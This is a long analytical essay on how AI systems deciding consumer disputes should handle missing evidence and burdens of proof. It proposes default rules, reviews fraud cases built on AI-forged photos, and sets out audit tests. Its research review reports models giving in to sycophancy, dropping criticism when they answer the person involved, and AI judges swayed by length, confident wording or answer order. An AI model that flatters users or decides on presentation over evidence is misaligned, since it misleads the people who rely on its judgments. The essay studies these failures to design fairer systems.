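| Uses technical language | 0.24 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Adds irrelevant text | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Adds an empty web link as a source | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.31 |

These changes mostly helped the merchant, no matter who made them. Even when a consumer threatened to complain, support moved to the merchant. One participant thought a consumer's threat was closer to an emotional outburst, while a merchant's seemed "normal or official". Participants also read a merchant's offer of compensation as sincere and a consumer's request for it as unreasonable. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a weaker party can't overcome its disadvantage by copying the way companies write.

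The experiment provides little evidence about burdens of proof, because Li and colleagues asked participants only whose statement was more reasonable or credible. They didn't tell participants who had to prove what, or what to do if they couldn't decide.

### Advice with an AI label

The researchers wrote the advice themselves beforehand, using the volunteers' verdicts and reasons, and told participants that it came from an AI. The experiment therefore measures how people treat advice they believe is from an AI, and can't show which side a model would favour.

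Li and colleagues conclude that the advice weakened most of the biases but strengthened the effect of citing rules and created a new bias, trust in empty links. The table that seems to support this compares each group with its own starting point, which doesn't establish that the two groups differ. When the researchers compared the groups directly, only the result for threats was significant (p = 0.014), and the difference for platform rules was close to zero (p = 0.60). They made eleven such comparisons. If these were independent, at least one result that strong would turn up by chance about 14% of the time. There is therefore only weak evidence that the advice helped and almost no evidence that it did harm.

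The kind of reasons the advice gives may matter more than its label. Suggestions that gave only reasons against the losing party moved people towards the consumer (p = 0.008). Those that gave reasons for the winner, or a mixture, had no significant effect. An official who signs AI drafts might also react to whose weaknesses the draft lists, but the study didn't test that.

### Models that name the stronger party

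In *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) asked three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which party was stronger in 104 car insurance disputes from India's national consumer commission and 351 disputes over internet domain names. All three models are small and date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the pattern of their errors is still useful.

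In the insurance disputes, the customer won 66% of the time. The best method had each of three models label every argument strong or weak, then took a majority vote, and it named the right winner in 80% of cases. Mistral was right in 44% of cases when the prompt only asked for the stronger party, and in 77% when it had to label the arguments first.

In one of these disputes, a truck owner said that thieves took his vehicle on 23 December 2002, four days after he had insured it. The insurer said the theft happened on 18 December, the day before the policy began. GPT-4o-mini labelled the insurer's date weak because it rested only on the company's assertion. The owner also claimed that he had shown the truck to the insurer's employee, and the model labelled this claim strong because it was "reasonable", although no document supported it. Treating the two claims differently is correct if the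 insurer has to prove fraud, but unfair if each side has to prove its own account. The model reached the same result as the commission, but its answer doesn't show which rule it applied in labelling the claims.

The models favoured one side more clearly in domain name disputes, where a trademark owner complains that someone else has registered a web address containing its mark. Complainants won 67% of the 351 cases, but Mistral predicted a win for the complainant in all but two. The other models also favoured complainants, though less strongly. Even in the best setting, Llama recognised only 31% of the respondents who had won. Together with its overall accuracy of 72%, this means it correctly identified about 36 of the 117 winning respondents and about 217 of the 234 winning complainants.

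### A misplaced burden or a base rate?

Under domain name rules, a trademark owner who files a complaint must prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. Doubtful cases should therefore go to the holder, and a model that decides most of them for the trademark owner appears to reverse the burden of proof.

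A model that can't tell which complaints should succeed will be right most often if it always picks the complainant. That would score 67%, the same as Mistral. The lean towards complainants may also come from the cases that Pawar and colleagues left out. Of 3,681 decisions from 2021, they dropped 3,330 in which the respondent filed no formal answer, because complainants very often win the disputed address in such cases. If complainants won all of those, they won 97% of the full set. A model trained on published decisions may have learned what happens to respondents who stay silent and then applied it to respondents who answered, though nobody has checked this.

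The prompt is a third possible cause. It doesn't mention a burden of proof, and its instructions for labelling arguments define a strong argument, for either side, as one supported by verifiable facts and credible evidence. Under that definition, a respondent who merely denies bad faith has a weak argument, even though he doesn't have to prove anything.

*DRAssist* can't show that models fail to apply the burden, because nobody told them to. Running the same 351 cases with the burden stated in the prompt would help explain the result. If Llama then correctly identified many more of the cases that respondents won, the missing instruction was probably the cause; otherwise, the base rate would be the better explanation.

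It is also not certain how thin the evidence was, because the models read summaries made from the final decisions, with the outcomes removed. A human decision-maker had already picked out what mattered, and an AI adjudicator given a raw case file would have to do that itself.

### Cues that move AI judges

Much more research exists on "AI judges", models that developers use to compare AI systems by picking the better of two chatbot answers. Tests of these judges measure whether they can prefer a well-presented answer to one with better content, although they don't decide disputes and neither answer belongs to a party with records or money at stake.

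Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. For most style cues, they rewrote the worse answer to include the cue and the better answer to avoid it. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The table gives results for three of their 18 judges. Its last column is an untested inference about how the same cue might appear in the dispute over the €900 payment.

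| Cue that favours the worse answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Possible equivalent in the bank's file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 66% | 11% | 31% | Pages of terms and standard explanations |
| Citations | 28% | 3% | 6% | References to security standards |
| Confident wording | 35% | 6% | 10% | "Our records confirm", against her "I think I was at work" |
| Specific detail | 46% | 2% | 6% | Times and device numbers, without the log itself |
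| Attractive formatting | 41% | 22% | 14% | A report with headings, against a plain email |
| First place in the prompt | 53% | 10% | 9% | The bank's statement at the top |

Some of these changes are noise. Across all the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones. Small models trained specifically as judges were often worse than general ones. Confident wording turned 68% of Prometheus-7B's correct verdicts into wrong ones, for example.

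A better file can legitimately affect the outcome. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a legal decision-maker has to be open to persuasion by the parties. If the bank quotes a device number and attaches the log, the detail is evidence and should count. But it is a problem if the number persuades the model without the log, because the customer can't offer similar detail and may hedge because she is honest about what she doesn't know.

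### What has changed in 2026

Several of these cues have less effect on newer models. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested seven AI judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They subtracted the verdict changes that occur when a judge receives the same prompt twice. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts of the 2026 models, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older ones. By the researchers' standard, a claim that most people prefer one answer didn't bias any of the 2026 models either.

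GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but all five 2026 models marked them down. Invented citations also tended to hurt the answers that contained them. A bank that fills its file with boilerplate might therefore damage its case, but a customer might also lose a good claim because she included a doubtful legal reference from a chatbot. The test used only made-up citations, some of them implausible, so it doesn't show how the models treat real ones.

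Emotional tone still affected verdicts. This could matter when a customer writes fearfully about her rent and the bank replies formally. Rewriting the answers to be more emotional may also have made them less clear, so tone may not explain the whole effect.

The order of the answers still affects some models' verdicts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons when the answers swapped places. They also found that asking a model several times and taking a majority vote barely helps, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Five votes raised the accuracy of the smallest model they tested only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

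A deployer that handles thousands of small claims may prefer a cheaper model. Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied models that return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text, which cost about one thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 AI judge. All eight they tested reacted to order and tone. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

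In most of the tests, irrelevant cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. If the same is true of dispute files, such cues have the most influence in close cases, which are the ones a burden of proof is supposed to settle.

### Evidence against a simple lean to the powerful

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models from 2025 the same employment discrimination case and varied only the company's prestige. The models made the prestigious company pay about 1.6 to 3 times as much as the ordinary one. Liu compared this with a figure of 3 times for people.

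A well-known bank might therefore do worse than an obscure one. But the amount of compensation is a separate question from who wins, and models may award more against a prestigious company because it seems able to afford more. The study is also small, with ten valid answers per model, and the answers varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards, for example, ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

### Hearing only one side

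Many complaints start in a chat window, where the model gets only one person's account. Language models tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares what seven models conclude about someone's conduct with what they write to that person. In one example, a juror had hidden a connection to the defendant and pushed the jury towards a conviction. A model called this "highly unethical" when asked for an independent judgment. In a reply addressed to the juror, the only criticism was that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. All seven models shifted towards agreement, more often by leaving criticism out than by softening it.

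The same thing happens with legal questions. *DLawBench* (2026) tests models as lawyers who interview a client and write a memo. The models often used sound legal knowledge to build a case on the client's account without reconciling that account with the court record. Some loyalty to the client is part of a lawyer's job, but an adjudicator that did this would have decided the facts before hearing the other side.

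Which party benefits probably depends on who is using the system. A model that chats with the customer may come to favour her account. If a bank employee pastes in the bank's notes and asks for a draft decision, the same tendency would favour the bank. This too is an inference, because neither study tested an adjudicator.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the habit of siding with the user more cleanly. It uses 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about washing up. Each dispute has four versions, which differ only in which side the user claims as their own and which side comes first. This separates agreement with a position from agreement with the speaker. But disputes between flatmates rarely involve one party holding all the records.

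*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had twenty models judge 500 invented criminal cases in the role of different jurors, with and without a statement from the defendant. Each case received 960 predictions, and the most common charge accounted for only 64.5% of them on average. The predictions were unanimous in just three cases. This disagreement reflects differences between models and juror profiles as well as statements, so it doesn't measure the effect of the statement alone. Silence also means something different in these cases, because a criminal defendant usually has a right to stay silent and a bank asked for its log does not.

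### Taking the evidence away

A model can apply a burden of proof only if it detects that the evidence is insufficient. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) lists this as an open problem and calls models "notoriously poor" at assessing their own certainty. Experiments that remove evidence have produced more mixed results.

The most encouraging result comes from *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), which replaced the evidence for 300 claims with material about other claims. One model withheld a verdict on all but 43 claims, and a larger one on all but 21. Of those verdicts, 63% and 81% respectively were correct, which suggests that the models often relied on facts from their training. That can't help with a disputed card payment, because the training data doesn't show whether the customer made it.

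*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) found nearly the opposite when models worked as investigators who decide when to close a case. The researchers removed all the evidence behind the known conclusion and compared the results with those from a control file of the same size. Gemini still closed 93% of the cases, only 7 percentage points fewer than with the control file. Another model closed 87%, a drop of 6 points. After special training, the second model closed 26 points fewer. Some of the remaining evidence may have justified closing a case anyway, which would make the untrained models look worse than they are.

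The difference may come from what was left in the file. The fact-checkers had material that was plainly about something else, while the investigators still had plenty on the right subject. A payment dispute with no device log is more like the investigators' case, because the file still contains a complaint, a refusal letter and the bank's terms.

Models are also bad at noticing missing information when nobody points it out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI judges checked clinical notes against versions with deliberate errors. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.50 is chance. The best method scored 0.53 when a fact had appeared twice and only one mention was removed. By analogy, an adjudicator may be especially likely to miss that a device record is absent if the bank's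 letter mentions it in passing.

An incomplete record can even override evidence the model has been given. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether AI judges notice that a newer document has replaced an older one. The judges usually noticed when they had only the two texts. They then also received an official record that omitted the link between the documents.

| AI judge | Replacements caught from the texts alone, out of 24 | Caught with the incomplete record |
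|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24 | 10 |
| Gemini | 22 | 4 |
| Claude | 19 | 12 |
| Gemma | 17 | 0 |

The researchers suspected the wording was at fault because the record listed the old document as "in force". They changed this to "no replacement recorded", which was true, but the judges did hardly any better. The test covered documents, not disputes, but it is the closest published parallel to the input form that records a blank answer about signs of intrusion as "no".

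*PROSE* (2026), a paper on "guilty bias" in models that predict criminal judgments, rewrites a case into four versions with progressively less evidence. The facts fully support the charge in the first, support it with less detail in the second, no longer support it in the third, and are absent from the fourth. Because criminal law fixes the burden of proof in advance, the correct answer in the last two versions is an acquittal, and any conviction is an error about the burden or the evidence.

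### Reassigning the burden

No published experiment appears to keep a dispute file fixed and change only the instruction about who has to prove the point. So it is unknown whether a current model, given a file with no evidence, would switch from granting a refund to refusing one when its instruction changes from "refund unless" to "refuse unless". It is also unknown how the model would decide if its instructions didn't say who has to prove the point.

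It is also unclear whether a model treats a missing record differently depending on who could have supplied it. A model might count the missing log against the customer because she is the one asking for money. It might also write that the bank bears the burden and then refuse the refund because she sent no documents. An auditor would therefore have to compare outcomes as well as read the model's reasons.

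The AI judges in Lukassen and colleagues' tests were clearly told to ignore the order of the answers, yet all eight of the cheap models changed verdicts when the order changed. A clear sentence about the burden may therefore not be enough, even though current models follow instructions well.

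## How should the default be set in a deployed system?

Nobody has published a test of how a current model decides a case with no evidence on file when its instructions don't say who bears the burden of proof, so a deployer that leaves this out is guessing at the result. Specifying the burden takes some work, because one dispute can involve several burdens, as the €900 payment does, and each disputed fact needs its own default.

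Where the law already assigns a burden, the deployer has to follow it. The deployer still has to decide practical matters, such as which record to request, how long to wait, and what to do if nothing arrives.

### Seven steps for each disputed fact

1. List the facts that the parties actually dispute. "Was there fraud?" is too broad, because it combines what happened, who did it and what that person intended.
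2. Note who holds evidence on each fact and what each side would have to spend to get it. The side with the cheaper access should normally produce it.
3. Ask how easily that side could forge the evidence. If forgery costs almost nothing, look for another kind of evidence, preferably something that a person outside the dispute can confirm.
4. Compare the harm of the two possible mistakes, and set the standard of proof accordingly unless the law has already set one.
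5. Fix the weaker party's initial showing. Nearly every honest person in that position should be able to provide it, and a dishonest one should find it harder.
6. Name the exact record, the period it must cover and the deadline.
7. State the result if the record doesn't arrive, for each likely reason.

Sometimes the party that can most easily produce evidence can also most easily fake it. It is then usually better to ask that party for evidence that is harder to fake. Shifting the burden to the other side is a poor solution if that side has no evidence to submit.

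### The €900 payment as a written instruction

The bank and the customer dispute whether the payment passed the required check without a fault, and whether she consented to it. European payment law requires the bank to prove the first point and, on the better reading, the second too. The cost comparison also supports putting the burden on the bank, since it can retrieve its log for €5.

A bank employee is more likely to leave an unfavourable line out of a log than to alter one, because the bank would risk far more than €900 if anyone discovered the alteration. The instruction should therefore specify the complete log and the device history instead of a summary. The shop's delivery address is a useful cross-check because the bank doesn't control it.

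"More likely than not" is a suitable standard if a wrong refund and a wrong refusal do about equal harm. The customer has to deny making the payment and describe what she remembers as her initial showing. Someone making a false claim can do that too, which would matter more if answering were expensive for the bank.

| The bank's response | What the adjudicator does next | Result if no other evidence of consent arrives |
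|---|---|---|
| No reply | Sends one reminder | Refund, and the silence may count as evidence against the bank |
| It deleted the log on schedule | Asks for the retention schedule and any remaining device records | Refund, with no finding that the bank hid anything |
| Its system is down | Allows one extension | Refund |
| Privacy law forbids disclosure | Offers redaction, or inspection by a person | Refund, with no finding against the bank if the legal obstacle is real |
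| Retrieval costs too much | Asks for the cost | Refund |

The customer gets her refund in every row because the bank carries the burden regardless of why it filed nothing. The bank's reason still affects what the adjudicator may write and what it may conclude on other points.

For a payment under the current EU rules, the instruction could read as follows:

When a customer denies consenting to a payment, the system should require the bank to prove that she more likely than not consented. Her denial is enough to start the case. The system should ask where her card and phone were and what happened before the payment, but it should not require documents or refuse a refund merely because she cannot answer. It should give the bank ten business days to supply the complete authentication log, the history of every device added to the account in the previous 90 days, and every alert it sent her in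 that time, with the address or number it used. It should also ask for the shop's delivery address if the bank can get it. It should mark each record "received", "requested but not received" or "not requested", and never read a blank as "no". A correct code shows that the payment passed a check, but does not by itself show consent. If the bank has not proved consent by the deadline, which may be extended once for a system failure or a privacy objection, the system should order a refund. If the bank alleges gross negligence, the system should order the refund and state that the bank may claim the money back separately. If the bank proves consent, the system should refuse the refund without stating that the customer lied. The decision should name every missing record and who had to supply it. The system should pass the case to a person if the bank accuses the customer of fraud or shows that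 she reported late, if a caller persuaded her to pay, or if an AI agent made the payment.

Under this instruction, the system grants the customer a refund if the bank files nothing, or if it files only evidence that the right code came from a phone enrolled two days earlier. It refuses the refund if the log shows her fingerprint on the phone she has used for three years. The instruction also covers a shop that charged her twice by mistake, because she only has to deny consenting to one payment, not allege fraud.

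The third line deals with a problem that Property Industry Eye's *AI meets inventory reports* describes in disputes over tenants' deposits. A tenant uploads the end-of-tenancy report and asks whether the landlord can charge her, but the AI cannot know what other records exist. An adjudicator with a list of expected records can at least see which ones are missing.

### A broken parcel and a photograph

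Suppose a buyer says that a €60 vase from a small online shop arrived broken, and sends a photograph. The marketplace's AI adjudicator must decide whether the shop has to refund her. She has less money and expertise than the marketplace, but she has the vase. The shop may have a video of the packing, which can't show what happened in the delivery van.

Photographs have become the usual proof in such disputes. Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Evidentiary Rules for Administrative Hearings*, discuss "pics or it didn't happen" as a folk rule that officials who decide benefit or licensing cases could formally adopt, though they acknowledge that people can fake photos. When anyone can make a convincing picture of a broken vase in a minute, honest and dishonest buyers can both supply one, so the picture hardly changes the probability that the vase is broken.

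EU sales law already splits the burden of proof in this dispute between the buyer and the seller. The buyer has to show that the vase is broken. If the damage appears within a year of delivery, the law generally presumes that it existed on delivery, and the seller has to prove otherwise. A forged photograph is therefore false evidence of the one fact the buyer has to prove.

### Forged images from customers and businesses

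Customers have used AI-generated photos to seek refunds from many kinds of shop. *AI Refund Scam* (Song, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the owner of a Los Angeles pizzeria had stopped a claim for a full refund based on an AI-generated photo of a burnt pizza. A Dubai café made a similar accusation in October (Husain, *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster*). Digiday reports that the bedding company Boll & Branch received photos of supposedly torn sheets. The chief executive noticed that cotton doesn't fray that way, and one picture carried an AI watermark. A check of recent complaints found a handful of similar images.

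Some of the best-documented cases come from China, where platforms often let buyers get a refund without returning the goods. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), in the newspaper *Workers' Daily*, describes a man in Hunan province who used AI to make durians and other expensive fruit look rotten. He obtained more than 100 refunds on goods worth over 16,000 yuan and resold the fruit, and a court convicted him of fraud. China Daily (2025) reports that a seller refunded 195 yuan for six supposedly dead crabs, then noticed that the numbers of males and females differed between the buyer's photos and videos. Police found that the buyer had faked the footage and detained him for eight days.

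Businesses and their workers forge images too:

- An Airbnb host in Australia demanded A$1,700 from a guest and supported the claim with a picture of an overflowing toilet. Walker (2026), in *Airbnb Host Tries To Scam Guest With An AI-Created Image*, reports that Reddit users found Google's SynthID watermark, an invisible mark that identifies output from Google's AI tools. According to the guest, the claim then failed.
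- A DoorDash driver in Texas marked an order as delivered and sent an AI-generated picture of the food at the customer's door, according to Small (2026), in *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery*. The customer posted a photo of his real door, which looked nothing like it.
- A landlord in Leeds used an AI image to claim that he had installed smoke detectors. Council inspectors visited and found otherwise, according to the OECD's *Landlord Uses AI-Generated Image to Fake Smoke Detector, Endangering Tenants* (2026).
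- In Germany, a car dealer demanded a refund from the person who had sold him a car and sent a picture of it in flames. The seller then found the undamaged car advertised online, according to the OECD's *Car Dealer Uses AI-Generated Image in Attempted Fraud* (2026).

These cases show that such fraud exists, but not how common it is. They also overrepresent bad forgeries, because undetected fakes aren't reported. *Retailers struggle to spot AI-doctored images in refund requests* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the fraud-detection company Forter found a 15% rise in AI-doctored refund claims. But Forter sells protection against this fraud, and a 15% rise doesn't show what share of claims is false.

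Several of the forgers failed because somebody could compare the image with the real item. Value Added Resource's *eBay Trading Card Sellers Warn Of Rising AI-Driven Refund Scam* describes a seller who refunded a buyer before noticing that the picture of the "damaged" card lacked its serial number and the player's blue socks. An AI adjudicator could make that comparison automatically if the seller had filed a photograph of the actual card.

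### Who has to show that the picture is fake?

Honest buyers will lose disputes if a seller can win just by calling a photograph fake. Matthewman (2026), a federal judge, proposes a rule to prevent baseless accusations in American federal courts in *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*. Whoever challenges AI evidence would first have to show grounds comparable to reasonable suspicion or probable cause, which would probably require an expert or a direct witness. Matthewman also wants the challenger to be able to find out who made the evidence, which tools they used, and how it can be verified.

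That threshold suits a lawsuit better than a dispute over a €60 vase. Even courts struggle to tell whether evidence is fake. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge dismissed the case after finding that the claimants had filed deepfakes. The judge also doubted other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to analyse them.

A small seller is in a worse position. A fruit seller in China Daily's report had filmed each package before delivery, and his daughter had spotted a trace of what looked like a watermark in the pictures. The platform rejected her complaint for lack of evidence, and its service centre could not determine whether AI had made the pictures.

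For small claims, an adjudicator can usually avoid the question. If the seller points to a specific oddity, such as a missing serial number, the adjudicator can ask the buyer for better evidence that the vase is broken. The seller doesn't win just by raising the doubt, and nobody has to accuse the buyer of forgery.

### Four ways to get better evidence

Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) suggests that insurers ask for several photos from different angles, with an object for scale, or hold a live video call in which an employee directs the camera. More photos add little once AI can make a consistent set. The Chinese law professor Zhao Jingwu recommended longer videos with specific actions because AI still handled them badly, but that advice dates from December 2025, and the crab buyer had already passed off a fake video by then. A live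 call with unpredictable requests is harder to fake, but it takes staff time and may be difficult for a buyer with poor eyesight or a slow connection.

Requiring the buyer to return the goods makes fraud harder, because a buyer who fakes damage to an intact vase can't easily send back a broken one. She could break it herself, but she would then be giving up the vase for her money, as in an ordinary return. The shop should pay for tracked postage so that she can prove she sent the parcel. Requiring a return works badly for food, and for a €6 mug that costs €8 to send back. 肖 describes a clothing seller who agreed to refund a buyer if she cut up the garment instead of returning it. The buyer sent a suspicious photo of the cuts and dropped the claim when challenged, but she filed it again the next day and the platform paid.

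An original image file may contain provenance data showing when and how the image was made. A lawyer told 肖 that platforms often compress uploads, which can destroy this data. A platform that wants the data therefore has to accept the original file. An AI watermark is good evidence of AI involvement, though an honest buyer may have used an AI tool only to brighten the picture. A missing watermark proves almost nothing, because some tools don't add one and forgers can remove it. Provenance requirements suit a business with its own camera system better than a buyer with a phone.

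**Random inspection.** Suppose returning the vase costs €8. Requiring a return for every claim costs €8 per claim, while requiring one for a random one in five claims costs an average of €1.60 per claim. A person who files false claims for €60 each will get an average of four refunds before the first return request. The fruit fraudster in Hunan might have needed to get 100 refunds without a return request, and the chance of that is about one in five billion.

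A buyer who lies once still gets the money four times out of five, and can drop the claim if asked to return the goods. The platform can discourage repeat attempts by requiring a return for every later claim from an account that has dropped one. This rule puts little burden on honest buyers but keeps a fraudster from profiting from repeated false claims. A fraudster could open a new account, so buyers with new accounts should have to return the goods from their first claim. The law professor Wu Shenkuo, quoted by 肖, proposed a similar division, with the system handling small ordinary claims and people reviewing frequent refunds, new accounts and large orders.

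For the vase, the best default is probably a refund once the buyer sends it back. For cheap items, photos would be enough, except when the system randomly asks for a return. If she doesn't return the vase by the deadline, the shop keeps the money. There should be an exception if the shop told her to throw it away, or if the pieces were dangerous and she disposed of them before anyone asked for them. In those cases, the adjudicator can arrange a live call about the packaging or pass the case to a person.

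The same steps give a different result when a landlord or host claims damage. Which?'s *How your holiday rental could charge you £500 for damages* describes a guest who had no way to prove that a carpet was already damaged when he arrived. The host can inspect the property before each stay, so should have to file dated pictures from before and after. Since a host can forge those too, a disputed claim for a large sum should require either an inspection or a repair invoice that the adjudicator can check with the tradesperson.

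Stricter proof requirements also hurt honest people. Debevoise warns insurers against delaying or wrongly denying legitimate claims, and notes that insurers often pay the undisputed part of an exaggerated claim when the proof of fraud isn't conclusive. An adjudicator can do the same if it assesses each fact separately. If a real scratch costs €300 to repair and an altered photo makes it look like €2,000 of damage, the adjudicator can accept the €300 and refer the rest to a person.

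### Who should choose when the deployer is a party?

Suppose a bank's AI adjudicator receives 200 disputed payments a year, each for €900 and none with a log. Refusing refunds by default instead of granting them would then save the bank €180,000 a year.

A fixed legal rule is the best answer where one exists, because neither party wrote it for the dispute, both can read it beforehand, and the deployer can't simply override it. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, for example, lists as potentially unfair any term that puts the burden of proof on a consumer when the law puts it on the business. But legislation is slow. It doesn't yet settle what happens when a customer's AI agent overspends, and it will rarely specify which log a bank has to file.

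An independent body could fill in those details and revise them each year as forgery gets easier. It would need data on real disputes and funding that doesn't depend on pleasing either side. A regulator, or a panel that banks and consumer groups appoint together, would be better suited to this than a company that the bank hires and can replace.

Parties of similar strength can set the rule by agreement, as a builder and a site owner might before construction starts. Either might later be missing a record, so both have a reason to want a fair rule. Once a dispute begins, each knows which rule would help them, and they are unlikely to agree. A bank customer who ticks a box to accept long standard terms hasn't meaningfully agreed to the rule they contain.

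The remaining option is to let the deployer decide, which is fast and draws on its knowledge of the records. Some discretion is hard to avoid, since somebody has to turn the law into a prompt. A reasonable limit would be to let the deployer choose defaults against itself, but require outside approval for any default in its favour. Approval must also be required when a default shifts the loss to a third party, as when a bank refunds customers generously and then recovers the money from the shop.

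A marketplace may have the same problem even when it isn't a party to the dispute. It earns money from both buyers and sellers, but a buyer can leave more easily than a small shop that depends on its ranking there. The clothing seller in the *Workers' Daily* report said that refusing refunds could bring bad reviews and make her shop less visible. Wu thinks some platforms have tilted the burden of proof and the review process too far towards buyers. An outside body should therefore approve the default whenever the deployer gains from one outcome, even if the deployer covers neither the refund nor the loss.

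### One rule for everyone, or judgment in each case?

American officials who decide benefit and licensing cases disagree about how far rules should bind them. When Wang and Cheng asked judges at a 2023 conference whether they would rather let parties present all available evidence regardless of the rules, 47% said yes and 53% said no. Supporters of free judgment value flexibility and trust experienced judges to weigh the evidence. Critics worry that similar cases will get different results and that parties can't predict what evidence they will need.

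Wang and Cheng suggest telling people beforehand what evidence a decision-maker expects, such as a receipt or a photo of a dangerous workplace, and making exceptions for extenuating circumstances. People can then collect the evidence while it still exists. For example, a buyer who knows she may have to return a broken vase will keep the pieces.

The advantage of a written rule is larger for an AI adjudicator, which may decide thousands of cases a week. If the deployer tells it to "use judgment about who should prove what," its training determines the default, which may change with the next model update. An auditor can also compare the results with a written rule.

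But when a uniform rule is wrong for one kind of case, it produces the same error in every case of that kind. Wang and Cheng discuss the mailbox rule, which presumes that a properly posted letter arrived. In unemployment cases, it requires the claimant to show that she never received a notice. That is reasonable for ordinary post, but it would have been disastrous if applied to Michigan's questionnaires, which claimants said the agency had sent to online accounts that many of them no longer checked.

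It is probably best to have a fixed rule for who must produce which record, and to use judgment in deciding how convincing the record is. A person should approve exceptions and write down the reason. If the same exception appears often, the rule needs changing.

### Is it neutral to favour the weaker party?

A bank could object that an adjudicator should find out what happened, and that instructing it to refund when in doubt makes it the customer's advocate. Banks and shops will trust the system's decisions less if they think it is biased, and their distrust may be justified.

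The usual reply, that every default favours someone, is correct. When the file contains no evidence, "refuse unless" helps the bank exactly as much as "refund unless" helps the customer, so removing the instruction wouldn't make the system neutral. But this doesn't justify any particular default, because even an arbitrary rule, such as one that every customer called Anna wins, would favour someone.

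A better defence is that the reasons for the default apply to both sides. The bank has to file its log because it has the log and can retrieve it easily, not because it is a bank. The buyer has to return the vase for the same reasons. A deployer can test its instruction by swapping the parties' names and records. If the customer held the only log and the bank had no access to it, the burden on that point should move to her.

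The rule "When in doubt, favour the consumer" fails this test. It also gives the wrong result when the business is one person selling fruit and the consumer is committing fraud. Instructions should therefore refer to the party that controls a named record and avoid words like "weaker".

Part of the objection still holds. People may reasonably think that losing €900 hurts a customer more than it hurts a bank, and want the standard of proof to reflect that. This is a value judgment that others may reasonably reject. Whoever makes it should build it openly into the standard of proof. If the model instead applies it by interpreting the customer's evidence more favorably, neither side can see or challenge it.

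### When a person should decide

Referring a case to a person helps when the person can do something the system can't, or when someone must be accountable for the decision. Missing evidence alone isn't a good reason to refer a case, because the person would lack the same evidence and the written default already covers that situation.

An accusation of fraud should always go to a person, because the customer can lose her account and reputation as well as the money. So should a case in which the law doesn't clearly assign the burden, or in which a person must inspect private records under restrictions. Suspected forgery should also go to a person if the buyer can't return the goods. An unstable result is another good reason to refer a case. If the adjudicator decides differently when it reads the bank's statement second instead of first, its decision doesn't rest on the evidence.

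EU privacy law also gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, so the deployer has to budget staff time for it. A deployer that receives 20,000 claims a year, refers 5% to reviewers and allows half an hour for each referral needs 500 hours. With much less time, the reviewers will mostly sign the system's drafts.

The reviewer should see the list of missing records before the draft decision, and must have the power to request them. Michigan's staff often repeated the agency's error because they worked from the same averaged wages. A reviewer who can't ask an employer for a payslip is unlikely to do better than the software.

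Referral needs its own default, because someone holds the money while the case is pending. If the bank keeps the €900 for three months, the customer has in effect lost the dispute for that time, and the bank has no reason to hurry. The instruction should require the bank to issue a provisional refund after a fixed period, and allow it to reverse the refund if it later proves consent. In the vase dispute, the marketplace can hold the €60, so neither the buyer nor the shop gains from delay.

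## How can an auditor find the default and test whether it is right?

An auditor has to establish which default the system applies and, separately, how many wrong decisions that default causes. A system can ignore a deployer's sound instruction, or follow an instruction perfectly but often reach the wrong result because the rule doesn't suit the disputes. The auditor can identify the default with little effort by using constructed cases. Counting wrong decisions also requires real disputes with complete records, because an invented payment has no real facts to check the decision against.

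### Five tests on constructed cases

The auditor starts with complete files on several hundred disputes, invented or adapted from closed cases, and changes one thing at a time. The last column assumes that the rule puts the burden on the record holder.

| Test | What the auditor changes | Measure | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | Removes everything except the customer's denial and the bank's refusal | Share of files that end in a refund | Nearly 100% |
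| One side's evidence | Removes only the bank's records, or only the customer's documents | Share of outcomes that change after each removal | Refusals that depended on the log become refunds; without proof from the bank, removing her documents changes nothing |
| Swapped labels | Exchanges the parties' names and descriptions, but not the facts | Share of pairs in which the winning side changes | Nearly 0% |
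| Reversed burden | Replaces "refund unless the bank shows authorisation" with "refuse unless the customer shows she did not authorise it" | Share of pairs in which the outcome follows the instruction | Nearly 100% on empty files; no change where the evidence is decisive |
| Reason for silence | Gives no reply, scheduled deletion, a system failure, privacy law or cost as the reason | Refund rate for each reason, and share of decisions that accuse the bank of hiding evidence | A refund every time, and no accusation where the reason is innocent |

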